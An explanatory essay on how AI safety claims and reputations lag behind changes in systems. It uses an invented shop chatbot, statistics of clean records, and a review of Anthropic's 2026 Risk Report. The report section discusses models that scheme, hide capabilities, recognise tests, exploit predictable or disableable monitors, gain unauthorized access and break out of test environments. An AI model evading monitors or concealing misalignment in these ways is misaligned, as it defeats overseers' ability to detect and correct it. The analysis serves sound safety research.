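# When a system's safety reputation outlives the facts that earned it

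## What a safety reputation is and what it rests on

People rely every day on systems they have no way to inspect. Airline passengers do not examine the aircraft, patients do not test their own pacemakers, and a shop that pays for access to an AI model never sees how the developer trained it. They go by other signs: a certificate, published test results, years without an accident, the maker's name. The beliefs they form that way about how safe a system, a safeguard or a company is make up its *safety reputation*. (A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from a system, such as a filter on a model's answers or a restriction on who may use it.)

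A good safety reputation usually rests on a narrower statement that someone once checked. A *safety claim* is a statement that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use, against stated threats, as of a stated date. Systems, their uses, and the people attacking them change after that date, so the claim can lose its support while people keep relying on it. *Reputational lag* is the time between a safety claim losing its support and people adjusting their reliance on it. There is also a lag when a bad reputation outlasts an improvement, though the usual harm then is that a useful system sits idle.

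*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) estimates that some evidence about AI stays valid for only months or even weeks, whereas evidence in traditional fields would hold for years. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the reasons for it are plausible: users change their behaviour once they have the system, and AI agents alter the environments they work in.

### The parts of a safety claim

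In an invented example, a developer sells a language model named Osprey, and an online shop wants it to answer customers' questions. In January the developer tests the model and tells the shop it is safe for the job. Stated in full, that claim has six parts.

| Part | January's claim |
|---|---|
| System version | The build of 12 January, with the shop's instructions, the developer's filter and no access to customer accounts |
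| Use | Answering questions about delivery and returns from the shop's help pages |
| Threats considered | Customers' honest mistakes, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) published by January |
| Acceptable risk | A harmful or seriously misleading answer in fewer than one conversation in 10,000 |
| Evidence | 40,000 simulated conversations without such an answer, and two weeks of attacks by hired testers |
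| Date | 15 January |

Most of these parts have *validity conditions*, facts that must stay true for the claim to hold. The build must still be the January build, the model must still have no access to accounts, and attackers must still be using roughly the methods that the hired testers used. By February the shop's staff will have shortened all this to "Osprey is safe", which omits the conditions.

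### Where developers make such claims

A safety reputation rests on *evaluations*, which are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, run before or after release. Their results depend on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, further training and computing time that testers use to bring out a model's full abilities. If testers put little effort into elicitation, a low score is poor evidence of what a determined user will get the same model to do.

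Developers report their evaluations and safeguards in a *system card*, a document they publish with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why a safety claim should name the version it covers. The two products have the same trained parameters but different safeguards, so applying one's test results to the other can mislead, and Anthropic notes throughout which one it tested. Cards also change after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September and had six entries in its change log by the end of the month, including a correction to health-evaluation scores that a misconfiguration had distorted.

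A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. It applies to all the company's most advanced models. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a single system is safe enough in a given setting. Its writer has to start from the assumption that the system is unsafe and convince the reader otherwise. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model.

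Of the four, the safety case most clearly requires validity conditions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls for a scope that specifies the system and its setting, lists which later changes the argument still covers and which require a new one, and states any time limit, assumptions and excluded uses. Its sketch of a scope allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it work in steps and use tools), plus a margin for further training. Once the system has used up those margins, the developer must write a new case.

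In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether the claim concerned the bare model or the model with its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant the laboratory or the whole of Google, with some 185,000 employees. The case was also meant to hold for "immediate successors" within four months, a limit with no measurable criterion attached. The reviewers' strongest objection was that the developer would spend those months trying to add some of the abilities whose absence the argument depended on, since awareness of its own situation and skill at planning make a model more useful. They write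 that without a way of maintaining its validity, even a well-built case "degrades silently".

### What October leaves of January's claim

On 3 March Osprey's developer ships an update under the same name, so the version part of the claim no longer holds. The 40,000 conversations are evidence about the old build, and the new one may be better or worse. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that when models are replaced rapidly, evidence about an earlier model does not apply to a later one by default, though evaluators can often reuse task definitions and scoring procedures. The developer could therefore have rerun January's test on the new build without redesigning it, but in this example nobody does.

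In June the shop connects Osprey to its customer accounts and lets it issue refunds. The use has changed, and in a sense so has the system again, since the tools are now part of it. The reviewers of DeepMind's case insist that an assessment must include the tools, memory, permissions, monitors and human overseers, whereas DeepMind's evaluations had covered only the model. The acceptable level of risk has also fallen, which is easier to miss. One bad answer in 10,000 conversations was tolerable when the shop only had to apologise for it. If a bad answer can send money to a stranger or reveal a home address, the shop may want no more than one in a million, and 40,000 clean conversations are far too few to establish that.

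By October, organised fraudsters have noticed the refunds and are using jailbreaks that first circulated over the summer. The part about threats now fails, and it would have failed even if neither company had changed the system since January.

The January result still stands, because the build of 12 January did pass. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, separates the age of a tested model from "claim currency", the extent to which a conclusion is still properly supported after things have changed. An old result remains evidence about the system tested, but the range of conclusions it supports shrinks. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls the same process "evidence decay" and observes that a claim can go stale even if the system never fails a release-time test. As of October, Osprey has not failed any release-time tests.

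### Timing the lag

Suppose the shop switches off the refund tool on 20 November, after a run of false refunds. The shop's lag began on 3 March, when the first validity condition lapsed and nobody repaired the gap, so it lasted eight and a half months. Counting from the October attacks would give less than two months. The developer's support staff might have stopped recommending the tool in early October, a lag of about seven months, and some customers will go on typing their addresses into the chat window for years. Any figure for lag should therefore state which claim and which audience it covers. New evidence can also end a lag. If the developer had retested in April and got a good result, the evidence would have supported the shop's reliance again, even if the shop had changed nothing.

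The definition refers to reliance because belief is hard to observe and people don't always act on what they believe. If a manager says she has stopped trusting Osprey but leaves the refund tool running, she has not adjusted her reliance.

Even when a developer openly revises a safety claim, some readers keep relying on the old one. In the September card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models as low, where it had previously said very low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

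### Who relies on the claims, and what they can observe

The public sees the least of a system, only its answers, its brand and whatever reaches the news. Published research is of limited help. Iacono audited 40 studies of generative AI that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. In 35 of them, at least one of the tested model families already had a public successor by publication, and only seven studies identified a model precisely enough to determine which build was tested. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these proportions can't be generalized to the whole field. Still, someone who reads about one of these results in a newspaper has little chance of working out which system it concerns.

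Developers who build on someone else's model, like the shop, see its outputs, its documentation and some technical data that come with each reply. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested how much developers can learn from such data. Over two months they repeatedly sent the same request to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 "fingerprints", codes that OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration behind a reply. The steadiest of the six, a name that includes a fixed date, returned 37 different codes. A new code may reflect only different hardware, so the shop cannot tell from the codes how many changes matter for safety, or which ones do.

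Unlike customers, regulators can demand documents and open proceedings, but they still can't always identify the right system. In late December 2025, Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was reported to be able to generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission and a group of US state attorneys general took action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

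No single party can monitor all the validity conditions. The developer sees the most, since it holds the parameters, logs and change history, but it may not see what its customers connect to the model. In the Osprey case, the developer knows about the March update, the shop knows about the June tools, and the fraudsters are the first to know about the October method.

### Failures that resemble lag

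Some safety claims are unsupported from the start, as the developer's claim of resistance to attack would have been if the January testers had asked only polite questions. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) offers policymakers three questions for catching such claims when they are first made: what exactly is the claim, what did the company test, and do the two match? Its main example is treating scores on GPQA, a benchmark of science questions, as proof of general reasoning ability. Ristea and Mavroudis make a related distinction between a claim that is wrong and one that is "unbound", which may be true of some system, though nobody can any longer establish which system. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. When an October test of Osprey contradicts the January result, either the January test was flawed or the model has changed, and the shop cannot tell which.

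Fraud depends on what the speaker knows. A developer who sells the filter as working in January, knowing that it does not, has made a claim that was false from the start. Fraud can also begin later. If the developer learns in October that the claim is no longer true and leaves it on the website, the developer is deliberately prolonging the lag between the facts and what its customers believe, so fraud and lag can coexist.

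Gradual acceptance of known faults also differs from lag, in which the facts about a system change but people's beliefs about it don't. Suppose the shop's staff notice that Osprey sometimes refunds the wrong order, nothing terrible follows, and after some weeks they stop recording it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalization of deviance. The staff's beliefs about the system are accurate, but the level of risk they treat as acceptable has risen without anyone deciding that it should.

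### Two hard cases

If the March build is as safe as the January one but nobody has checked, the shop's belief is true and its reliance does no harm. By the definition, the shop is still in a lag because the claim has lost its support, which may seem pedantic.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and proposes testing this by making the system worse and seeing whether the trust falls. The shop's trust would have passed this test in January, when bad results would have stopped the purchase, but not in March, when the developer could have shipped a much worse build without reducing that trust. Such trust is unwarranted even while the system does what it is trusted to do. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise allows that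 trust can be appropriate, in the sense of fitting the facts, without being warranted. So lag measures how long people have relied on a system without support for doing so, separately from any harm done in that time, which may be zero.

On this reading, even a trivial patch starts a lag if the claim doesn't mention patches. A well-written claim specifies in advance which changes leave it valid and which are reassessment triggers, events that oblige someone to review it. Correcting a spelling mistake in the shop's instructions would leave it valid.

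The other case concerns a danger that nobody could yet have discovered. Suppose the October jailbreak uses a technique that no one had thought of before September to exploit a weakness Osprey had had since January. January's claim was not false as written, because it covered only jailbreaks published by then. It seems better to date the lag from when the people relying on the system, or someone acting for them, could first have found out, for instance when the earliest attacks left traces in the shop's logs. If the lag began in January, every system with an undiscovered flaw would have a lagging reputation from its first day, and "lagging" would mean only that the flaw was unknown. Until they could have found out, the customers were exposed to a danger, but their reliance matched the best evidence available. After that point they are in a lag, whether or not anyone is to blame.

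This excuses fewer people than it seems to. Osprey's version condition had lapsed in March, long before the new technique existed, and the developer could see that it had. If the shop were asked in December why it had still trusted the model, it might truthfully answer that nobody could have foreseen the attack. But it would still have been relying since March on tests of a different build.

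## What a clean safety record proves, and for how long

By the end of September, Osprey has answered the shop's customers for eight months without a serious incident. If anyone asked the staff why they trusted it, they would probably mention those eight months before they mentioned the January test. Their reasoning has three premises, and people tend to leave all but the first unspoken:

1. The system has caused no serious harm so far.
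2. If it had caused serious harm, someone would have noticed.
3. The system, its use and the threats to it will stay much as they have been.

Osprey's record fails the test of sameness, since at most four of its eight months cover a model that could issue refunds. But even when all three premises are true, a clean record only sets an upper limit on the rate of harm, and that limit falls as the record gets longer.

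### The rule of three

Suppose every use of a system has the same small chance q of causing serious harm, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance of n clean uses in a row is then (1 − q)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large q could be before a clean run of that length became surprising, and by convention "surprising" means a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q, so q ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) recommended this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

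Osprey's 40,000 clean test conversations therefore show that its rate of bad answers is below about 1 in 13,000, which meets the January limit of 1 in 10,000. The shop might want a limit of 1 in a million once refunds are involved, and the developer would need three million clean conversations to show that Osprey meets it.

The rule gives an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it, so the true rate may well be zero. It also doesn't give a 95% probability that the system is safe, because that probability would depend on what the observer believed before the trials began.

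It also assumes that people notice every failure. If they notice only a share d of them, n uses with no reported harm provide about as much evidence as dn fully monitored uses, and the bound rises to 3/(dn). If a shop learns of only one in ten misdirected refunds, it can conclude only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,300 after 40,000 conversations with none reported.

### Evidence for very rare harms

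A clean record has to be very long to show that a harm is extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discussed the standard for critical flight-control systems in airliners, which allows no more than one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, a single copy of the software would have to run without failure for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, to show that it meets this standard. A thousand aircraft in constant flight would still need about 340 years.

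Littlewood and Strigini put the same point in terms of prediction. Suppose an observer starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then watches a system run for t hours without failure. For that observer, the probability of a further s hours without failure is t/(t + s), so a thousand clean hours justify only even odds on the next thousand. They also considered other support, including good engineering practice and combinations of several kinds of evidence. It helps, but they judged it insufficient to establish a failure rate of one in a billion for complex software.

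In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to roughly 435 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover the 275 million miles. Estimating the fleet's actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

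No manufacturer would leave its software unchanged for twelve and a half years, so the miles would be driven by a series of different systems. Building a record long enough to assess the risk of a rare harm can easily take longer than the relevant facts stay the same.

It takes less time to show that a system avoids more frequent harms. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, the same hundred cars could show that they match the human rate of reported injuries after about two months of injury-free driving. A good record on a common harm is sometimes reasonable evidence about a rare one, because many fatal crashes are ordinary crashes at higher speed. It is much weaker evidence when the rare harm has a different cause. For example, a model's record of not insulting customers is very little evidence about whether it would help someone steal from them.

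### Starting from more than a record

People who trust a system usually have reasons besides its clean record, such as its design or the tests it passed. In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) asked how far a clean record can extend that confidence. They formalized the common practice of putting a system into limited use, waiting to see whether anything goes wrong, and then expanding its use. They proved that this practice is substantially sound in the right circumstances and worked out how much confidence it can justify.

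Suppose that before launch an engineer is 90% sure that a system has no dangerous fault, but has no idea how often it would fail if it had one. The system then survives n uses. A very faulty system would probably have failed already, and a very slightly faulty one would probably survive the next n uses too, so the risk over those uses is highest for a failure rate that gave the system about an even chance of surviving the first n. Even in that worst case, the engineer can put the chance of failure at no more than 2.6%, compared with 50% for an observer who started with no opinion. Over the next n/10 uses it is about 0.4%, which is a good argument for expanding in small steps.

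Almost all of the gain comes from the engineer's initial 90% confidence, which has to come from analysis of the system, not from its record. If the engineer was overconfident, the reassuring figures are wrong too. The calculation also assumes that the system and its operating conditions stay the same from one stage to the next.

When a developer replaces a system with a better one, carrying over the old system's record can make an assessor too optimistic, even though beliefs about the old version would seem pessimistic for the new one. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020) proved in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* that this can happen even if the assessor is certain that the new software is more reliable, when they start from the old software's reliability and then add clean tests of the new.

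An invented example helps explain the result. An old program either never fails or has a fault that makes it fail once in 100 uses, and the two are equally likely. Its engineers then make a change that, if the fault is there, reduces the failure rate to once in 10,000 uses. The new program passes 1,000 tests. The change has made the fault much harder to detect, since a program with it would now pass those tests nine times out of ten, so the correct expectation is about one failure in 21,000 uses. An assessor who reuses the old beliefs would reason that a program failing once in 100 uses would almost never pass 1,000 tests, conclude that the fault is almost certainly absent, and expect about one failure in 2.3 million uses, a rate roughly a hundred times too low.

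### When a safe system can turn unsafe

So far we have treated the failure rate as unknown but fixed. Reputational lag arises when the rate changes, and a small model shows how much a clean record proves in that case.

Suppose a system starts out safe and turns unsafe at rate λ, so the chance that it turns in a short time dt is λdt. It causes no incidents while safe. Once unsafe, it stays unsafe and causes visible incidents at rate μ. An observer sees only whether an incident has happened. Let p be the observer's probability that the system is safe now, given that no incident has happened so far.

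Over the next short interval, two quantities matter. The chance that the system is safe at the start and still safe at the end is p(1 − λdt). The chance that no incident occurs is 1 − (1 − p)μdt, because only an unsafe system can cause one. (A system might also turn unsafe and cause an incident within the same interval, but the chance of that is proportional to dt², which is small enough to ignore.) If the interval passes quietly, Bayes' rule gives the new probability as the first quantity divided by the second:

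p + dp = p(1 − λdt) / [1 − (1 − p)μdt]

For very small dt, dividing by 1 − x is the same as multiplying by 1 + x, so the right-hand side becomes p[1 − λdt + (1 − p)μdt]. Subtracting p and dividing by dt leaves

dp/dt = p[μ(1 − p) − λ]

The term μ(1 − p) is the reassurance gained from the absence of incidents, and λ is the constant loss of confidence from unseen change. Reassurance shrinks as confidence grows, because an observer who is already nearly certain learns little from another day without incidents. If μ is larger than λ, p settles where μ(1 − p) = λ, at 1 − λ/μ. If μ is less than or equal to λ, the bracket is negative for every p above zero, and confidence falls toward zero even though no incident has occurred.

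If λ = 0.05 a month, systems stay safe for 20 months on average. With μ = 0.5, an unsafe system has its first incident after about two months on average, and p settles at 1 − 0.05/0.5 = 0.9. With μ = 0.04, the first incident takes 25 months on average, and p falls towards zero. In the table, each observer starts at 95% confidence and no incident ever happens.

| Observer's assumptions | Start | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
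|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems change (λ = 0.05), incidents show quickly (μ = 0.5) | 95% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Systems change (λ = 0.05), incidents show slowly (μ = 0.04) | 95% | 59% | 41% | 19% |
| Nothing changes (λ = 0), incidents show slowly (μ = 0.04) | 95% | 97% | 98% | 99.5% |

The last two observers have seen the same five years of clean record. One is almost certain that the system is safe and the other thinks it probably isn't, only because the first assumes that nothing changes and the second allows for change. With λ set to zero, the equation becomes dp/dt = μp(1 − p), which is always positive, so the first observer grows more confident every day, however poor the chance of spotting trouble. A ​system's safety reputation can therefore keep rising after the system has become unsafe.

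Old evidence also loses its value in this model, even when incidents show quickly. With μ = 0.5, an observer who starts at 50% instead of 95% reaches 85% after six quiet months and is within half a point of 90% after twelve. By then the starting point hardly matters, so a ten-year record supports little more confidence than a one-year record. In the slow case the record barely helps. After a year, someone who watched the record would be at 59%, while someone who ignored it would be at 52%.

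The model simplifies real systems by assuming only two states, constant rates and no repairs. In practice, much of the risk of change is concentrated on the day of an update or a new connection, and an observer who knows the date should lower p at once rather than gradually. Incidents may not occur at random either. A fraudster who has found a hole may wait for a big payout before using it, and until then the system's record looks the same as a safe system's. The model also leaves out near misses and new tests, from which an observer can learn a good deal between incidents.

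The largest simplification is probably assuming that the observer knows λ and μ. A long period with no reported failures is equally consistent with a system that rarely changes and a system whose failures nobody can see. Waiting longer will not distinguish the two. Someone has to look for the failures directly, for instance by planting known faults and counting how many the monitors catch.

### Feynman's objection

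The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986 after 24 successful shuttle flights. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, criticized how NASA had used those flights to judge risk in an appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). Officials had often accepted a risk because earlier crews had flown with it and come back. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first pull of the trigger is little comfort for the next.

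Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ran from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss show only, with 95% confidence, that the chance was below about 1 in 8. If the engineers were right, NASA had a 79% chance of completing those 24 flights without a loss. The record was therefore consistent with the engineers' estimate and far too short to support the managers', which would take some 300,000 flights without a loss.

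Feynman's deeper complaint was about damage on flights that counted as successes. Hot gas had burned into the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. On one flight it burned only a third of the way through a ring, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that a bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should have carried undamaged. "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong," he wrote. Nobody understood why the damage varied between flights, so nobody had grounds to expect the damage on the next flight to stay within the earlier range. On the morning of the Challenger launch, the air was 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than at any previous launch, and the cold stiffened the seals.

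So a record can be clean by the definition in use and still be full of warnings. Feynman thought past flights were evidence about the next one to the extent that engineers knew why those flights went well, and could therefore tell when the reasons no longer applied.

### The argument from earlier models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies an argument from past safety to a system that changes with every release. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model for internal use. One section is about the risk that a misaligned model with wide access to an organization's systems might do something there that leads to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or planting flaws in a future model.

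Claim 3 of that section is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. "Unknown" means that there is no particular reason to think the misalignment exists, "severe" that it could contribute to one of the catastrophes under study, and "pervasive" that it would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should bring it out. Anthropic offers four grounds for the claim. The first, Claim 3.1, is that Anthropic trained its earlier models in similar ways, would have detected severe pervasive misalignment in them, and found none, so the new models are unlikely to have it.

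These are the shop's three premises, applied to models instead of months. The premise that harm would have been seen rests on the report's Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the oversight Anthropic depends on. The premise that the future resembles the past rests on the models being trained in similar ways.

The record is too short to prove much on its own. If Anthropic had built 20 earlier models, all clean, and each counted as an independent trial, then by the rule of three the chance that the next one is badly misaligned could still be as high as 15%. The trials are also not independent, because models that share training methods probably share flaws. A 15% chance is too high to call "very unlikely" when the harm is a catastrophe, so that claim has to depend heavily on the other grounds.

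The second ground, Claim 3.2, comes from experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned. The resulting misalignment was not subtle, which suggests that real misalignment would be easy to spot. Claim 3.3 is that the training of these particular models was unlikely to produce a model that behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards. Claim 3.4 rests on Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic says the four grounds make the danger "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely", in that order. Together they can support "very unlikely" if they would fail for different reasons. But the experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment both depend on a misaligned model being unable to hide its misalignment, and Anthropic accepts that if Claim 1 is false, many of the other claims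 fail too.

Claim 1 has its own evidence, and it is the kind Feynman wanted because it explains why the record should be clean. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says the claim is probably true for now, but that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognize the tests and hide those capabilities.

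The rest of the argument covers other routes to harm. According to Claims 2 and 4, the expected harm is low from misalignment Anthropic already knows about and, with less confidence, from severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Claims 5 and 6 concern the chance of stopping harm in time. Claim 7 is that the list of dangers is sufficient, and Claim 8 that the risk from someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

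Claim 5 rests on a statistical argument. A model that wanted to cause serious harm would need many attempts, some of them would fall where Anthropic is watching, and Anthropic would catch at least one. If the monitors catch even 5% of attempts at random, a model that tries 50 times has a 92% chance of being caught. This calculation assumes that detection is random, but Anthropic concedes that its monitoring misses some activity in ways that a model with enough awareness of its situation could predict, and that there are simple ways to disable it. When researchers asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses, the models did not name these. Mowshowitz points out that the second of the monitoring's two stages cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases threw away most of the real catches. In the model above, μ is therefore lower than the volume of monitoring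 suggests.

Other events of 2026 cast doubt on the assumption that harm would have been noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search of evaluation transcripts missed a January case in which a model gained unauthorized access to an outside system. Staff found the case only in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic's February report, published during those months, rated the relevant risk as very low, and the August report retroactively raised that rating to low. The February rating already lacked part of its support when it was published, but because no harm was visible, nobody had a reason to check.

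Anthropic states four limits on its misalignment argument. Three are ways harm could go unseen: models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, they may recognize tests more often than it believes, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The fourth is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case new models might not resemble old ones.

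Mowshowitz argues that last limit most strongly. A model smart enough to see that a scheme would fail and expose it has a reason not to try. It might hold back until long after it had gained the ability to scheme, then behave differently once the odds improved. On this view, we would expect earlier models to behave well whether or not they were misaligned, so their good behaviour is very weak evidence about a stronger successor. The argument is speculative, and the tests behind Claim 1 give some reason to doubt that current models could keep such a plan out of their written reasoning. But it identifies the main difference between this case and a fleet of cars. More capable software in a car does not tend to conceal its faults, whereas greater ability in a language model could make harm more likely and detection less likely, raising λ and lowering μ together. The result that Littlewood and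 his co-authors proved for replacements is discouraging even though it assumes that the new system is more reliable.

Anthropic has used this kind of argument before, with tighter limits. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) set conditions that a later model had to meet for the report's conclusions to apply to it. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. By February 2026, Anthropic was listing experience with prior models among its arguments. Two months later, it argued that its assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned Mythos Preview. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit working on AI safety, examines that step. Adding each model that passes to the record for the next is sensible if the checks are good, but if the checks share a blind spot, further passes don't strengthen the record.

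Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, while maintaining that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz accepts Claim 3 on Anthropic's definitions but leans towards "medium" for the overall risk, and says he came away slightly less reassured because he had expected stronger arguments. The ratings have no strict definitions, so it is hard to say how far apart the two are. This also leaves the safety claim without a stated level of acceptable risk, so a reader cannot work out how long a clean record would have to be to support it.

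In October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their developers' risk claims, published an outside review, but the terms of access limited what it could establish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the document and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers report that they changed some wording after its comments but none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

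Reviewers who have only the document can judge whether its conclusion follows from its premises, but to check whether Anthropic would have seen the harm, they need logs, transcripts and a chance to attack the monitors. A METR staff member had separately done a little of this checking by testing Anthropic's internal monitoring, and found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

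METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on much more information. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. This review covered a different risk, that AI speeds up AI research itself, so the two reviews aren't a controlled comparison. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic had judged that they had not.

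## Why trust changes more slowly than the facts

Even someone who reasons perfectly about a clean safety record can be slow to learn that a system has become unsafe, because its failures may rarely be visible. Real users and organizations are often even slower. This is surprising because psychologists have long held that trust is easier to destroy than to build.

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, made the best-known case for this asymmetry in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993). He reported a survey in which 103 college students imagined a nuclear power plant in their community and read 45 invented news items about it. For each item, the students said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and rated how strongly on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated each item as though it were the only one, according to the survey's archived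 record, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998).

Bad news affected trust far more than good news. Half the students gave one of the two highest impact ratings to a report that people living near the plant were in worse health than average. Fewer than one in five did so when the report said the neighbours were healthier than average. A year without reported safety problems did little to raise trust. The only good news that raised it substantially was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant and have legal authority to shut it down.

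If trust collapses this easily, it should rarely outlast the reasons for it.

### Losses that make no news

The students were reacting to news, but many declines in safety produce no news. They learned of a cover-up at the plant from the survey. Slovic gave visibility as one reason for the asymmetry, because an accident or a lie is a definite incident, while good management is hard to point to. But a decline in safety can be just as hard to see. Anthropic left its biological-weapons filters off for contractors' chats for nearly a year, and outsiders had nothing to react to during that time.

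Trust can be easily lost and still lag behind the facts. If it falls mainly after visible events, most of the lag is the time before one happens. The summer of 2026 roughly fits this. *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes ten weeks in which AI agents reportedly broke out of their test environments and hacked outside systems, and public mistrust of AI reached a record high. The survey that found this record mistrust also found that young adults were worried about their jobs, so the incidents explain at most part of it.

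Visibility is only part of the explanation. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) tested Slovic's asymmetry in two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply. People's responses depended on both the type of news and how much they had trusted the industry beforehand. Someone who already trusts a company may keep trusting it after hearing about an accident.

### When a good reputation makes investment less worthwhile

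A company's safety can also decline because the company has stopped paying for it. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013), in *Reputation for Quality*, analysed when stopping would be profitable. In their model, one firm sells a product of high or low quality to many buyers. The firm chooses a level of investment η between 0 and 1, which costs it cη per unit of time. Occasionally, at rate λ, a shock makes the old quality obsolete. The new quality is high with probability η and lasts until the next shock. Buyers see neither the investment nor the quality. They pay a price equal to the firm's reputation x, which is the probability they assign to the quality being high.

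Over a short time dt, investing makes a difference only if a shock arrives, which has probability λdt. Let V_H be the value of the firm when its quality is high and V_L its value when its quality is low. The firm gains by investing when

c < λ(V_H − V_L)

The gap V_H − V_L depends on the firm's reputation and on the kind of event buyers learn from. In the simplest version, buyers learn either from breakthroughs that only a high-quality firm can produce, such as a successful drug trial, or from breakdowns that only a low-quality firm can suffer. A breakthrough raises x to 1, and a breakdown cuts it to 0.

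| Buyers learn from | Change in price for a firm at x = 0.95 | Change in price for a firm at x = 0.20 | Firms that invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs (good news) | +0.05 | +0.80 | Those with low reputations |
| Breakdowns (bad news) | −0.95 | −0.20 | Those with high reputations |

In the good-news case, a firm whose reputation is above a certain cutoff does better by investing nothing. It saves the cost of investing at once, its existing quality lasts until the next shock, and a further breakthrough would hardly raise its price. Buyers understand this, so the firm's reputation drifts down towards the cutoff until another breakthrough restores it.

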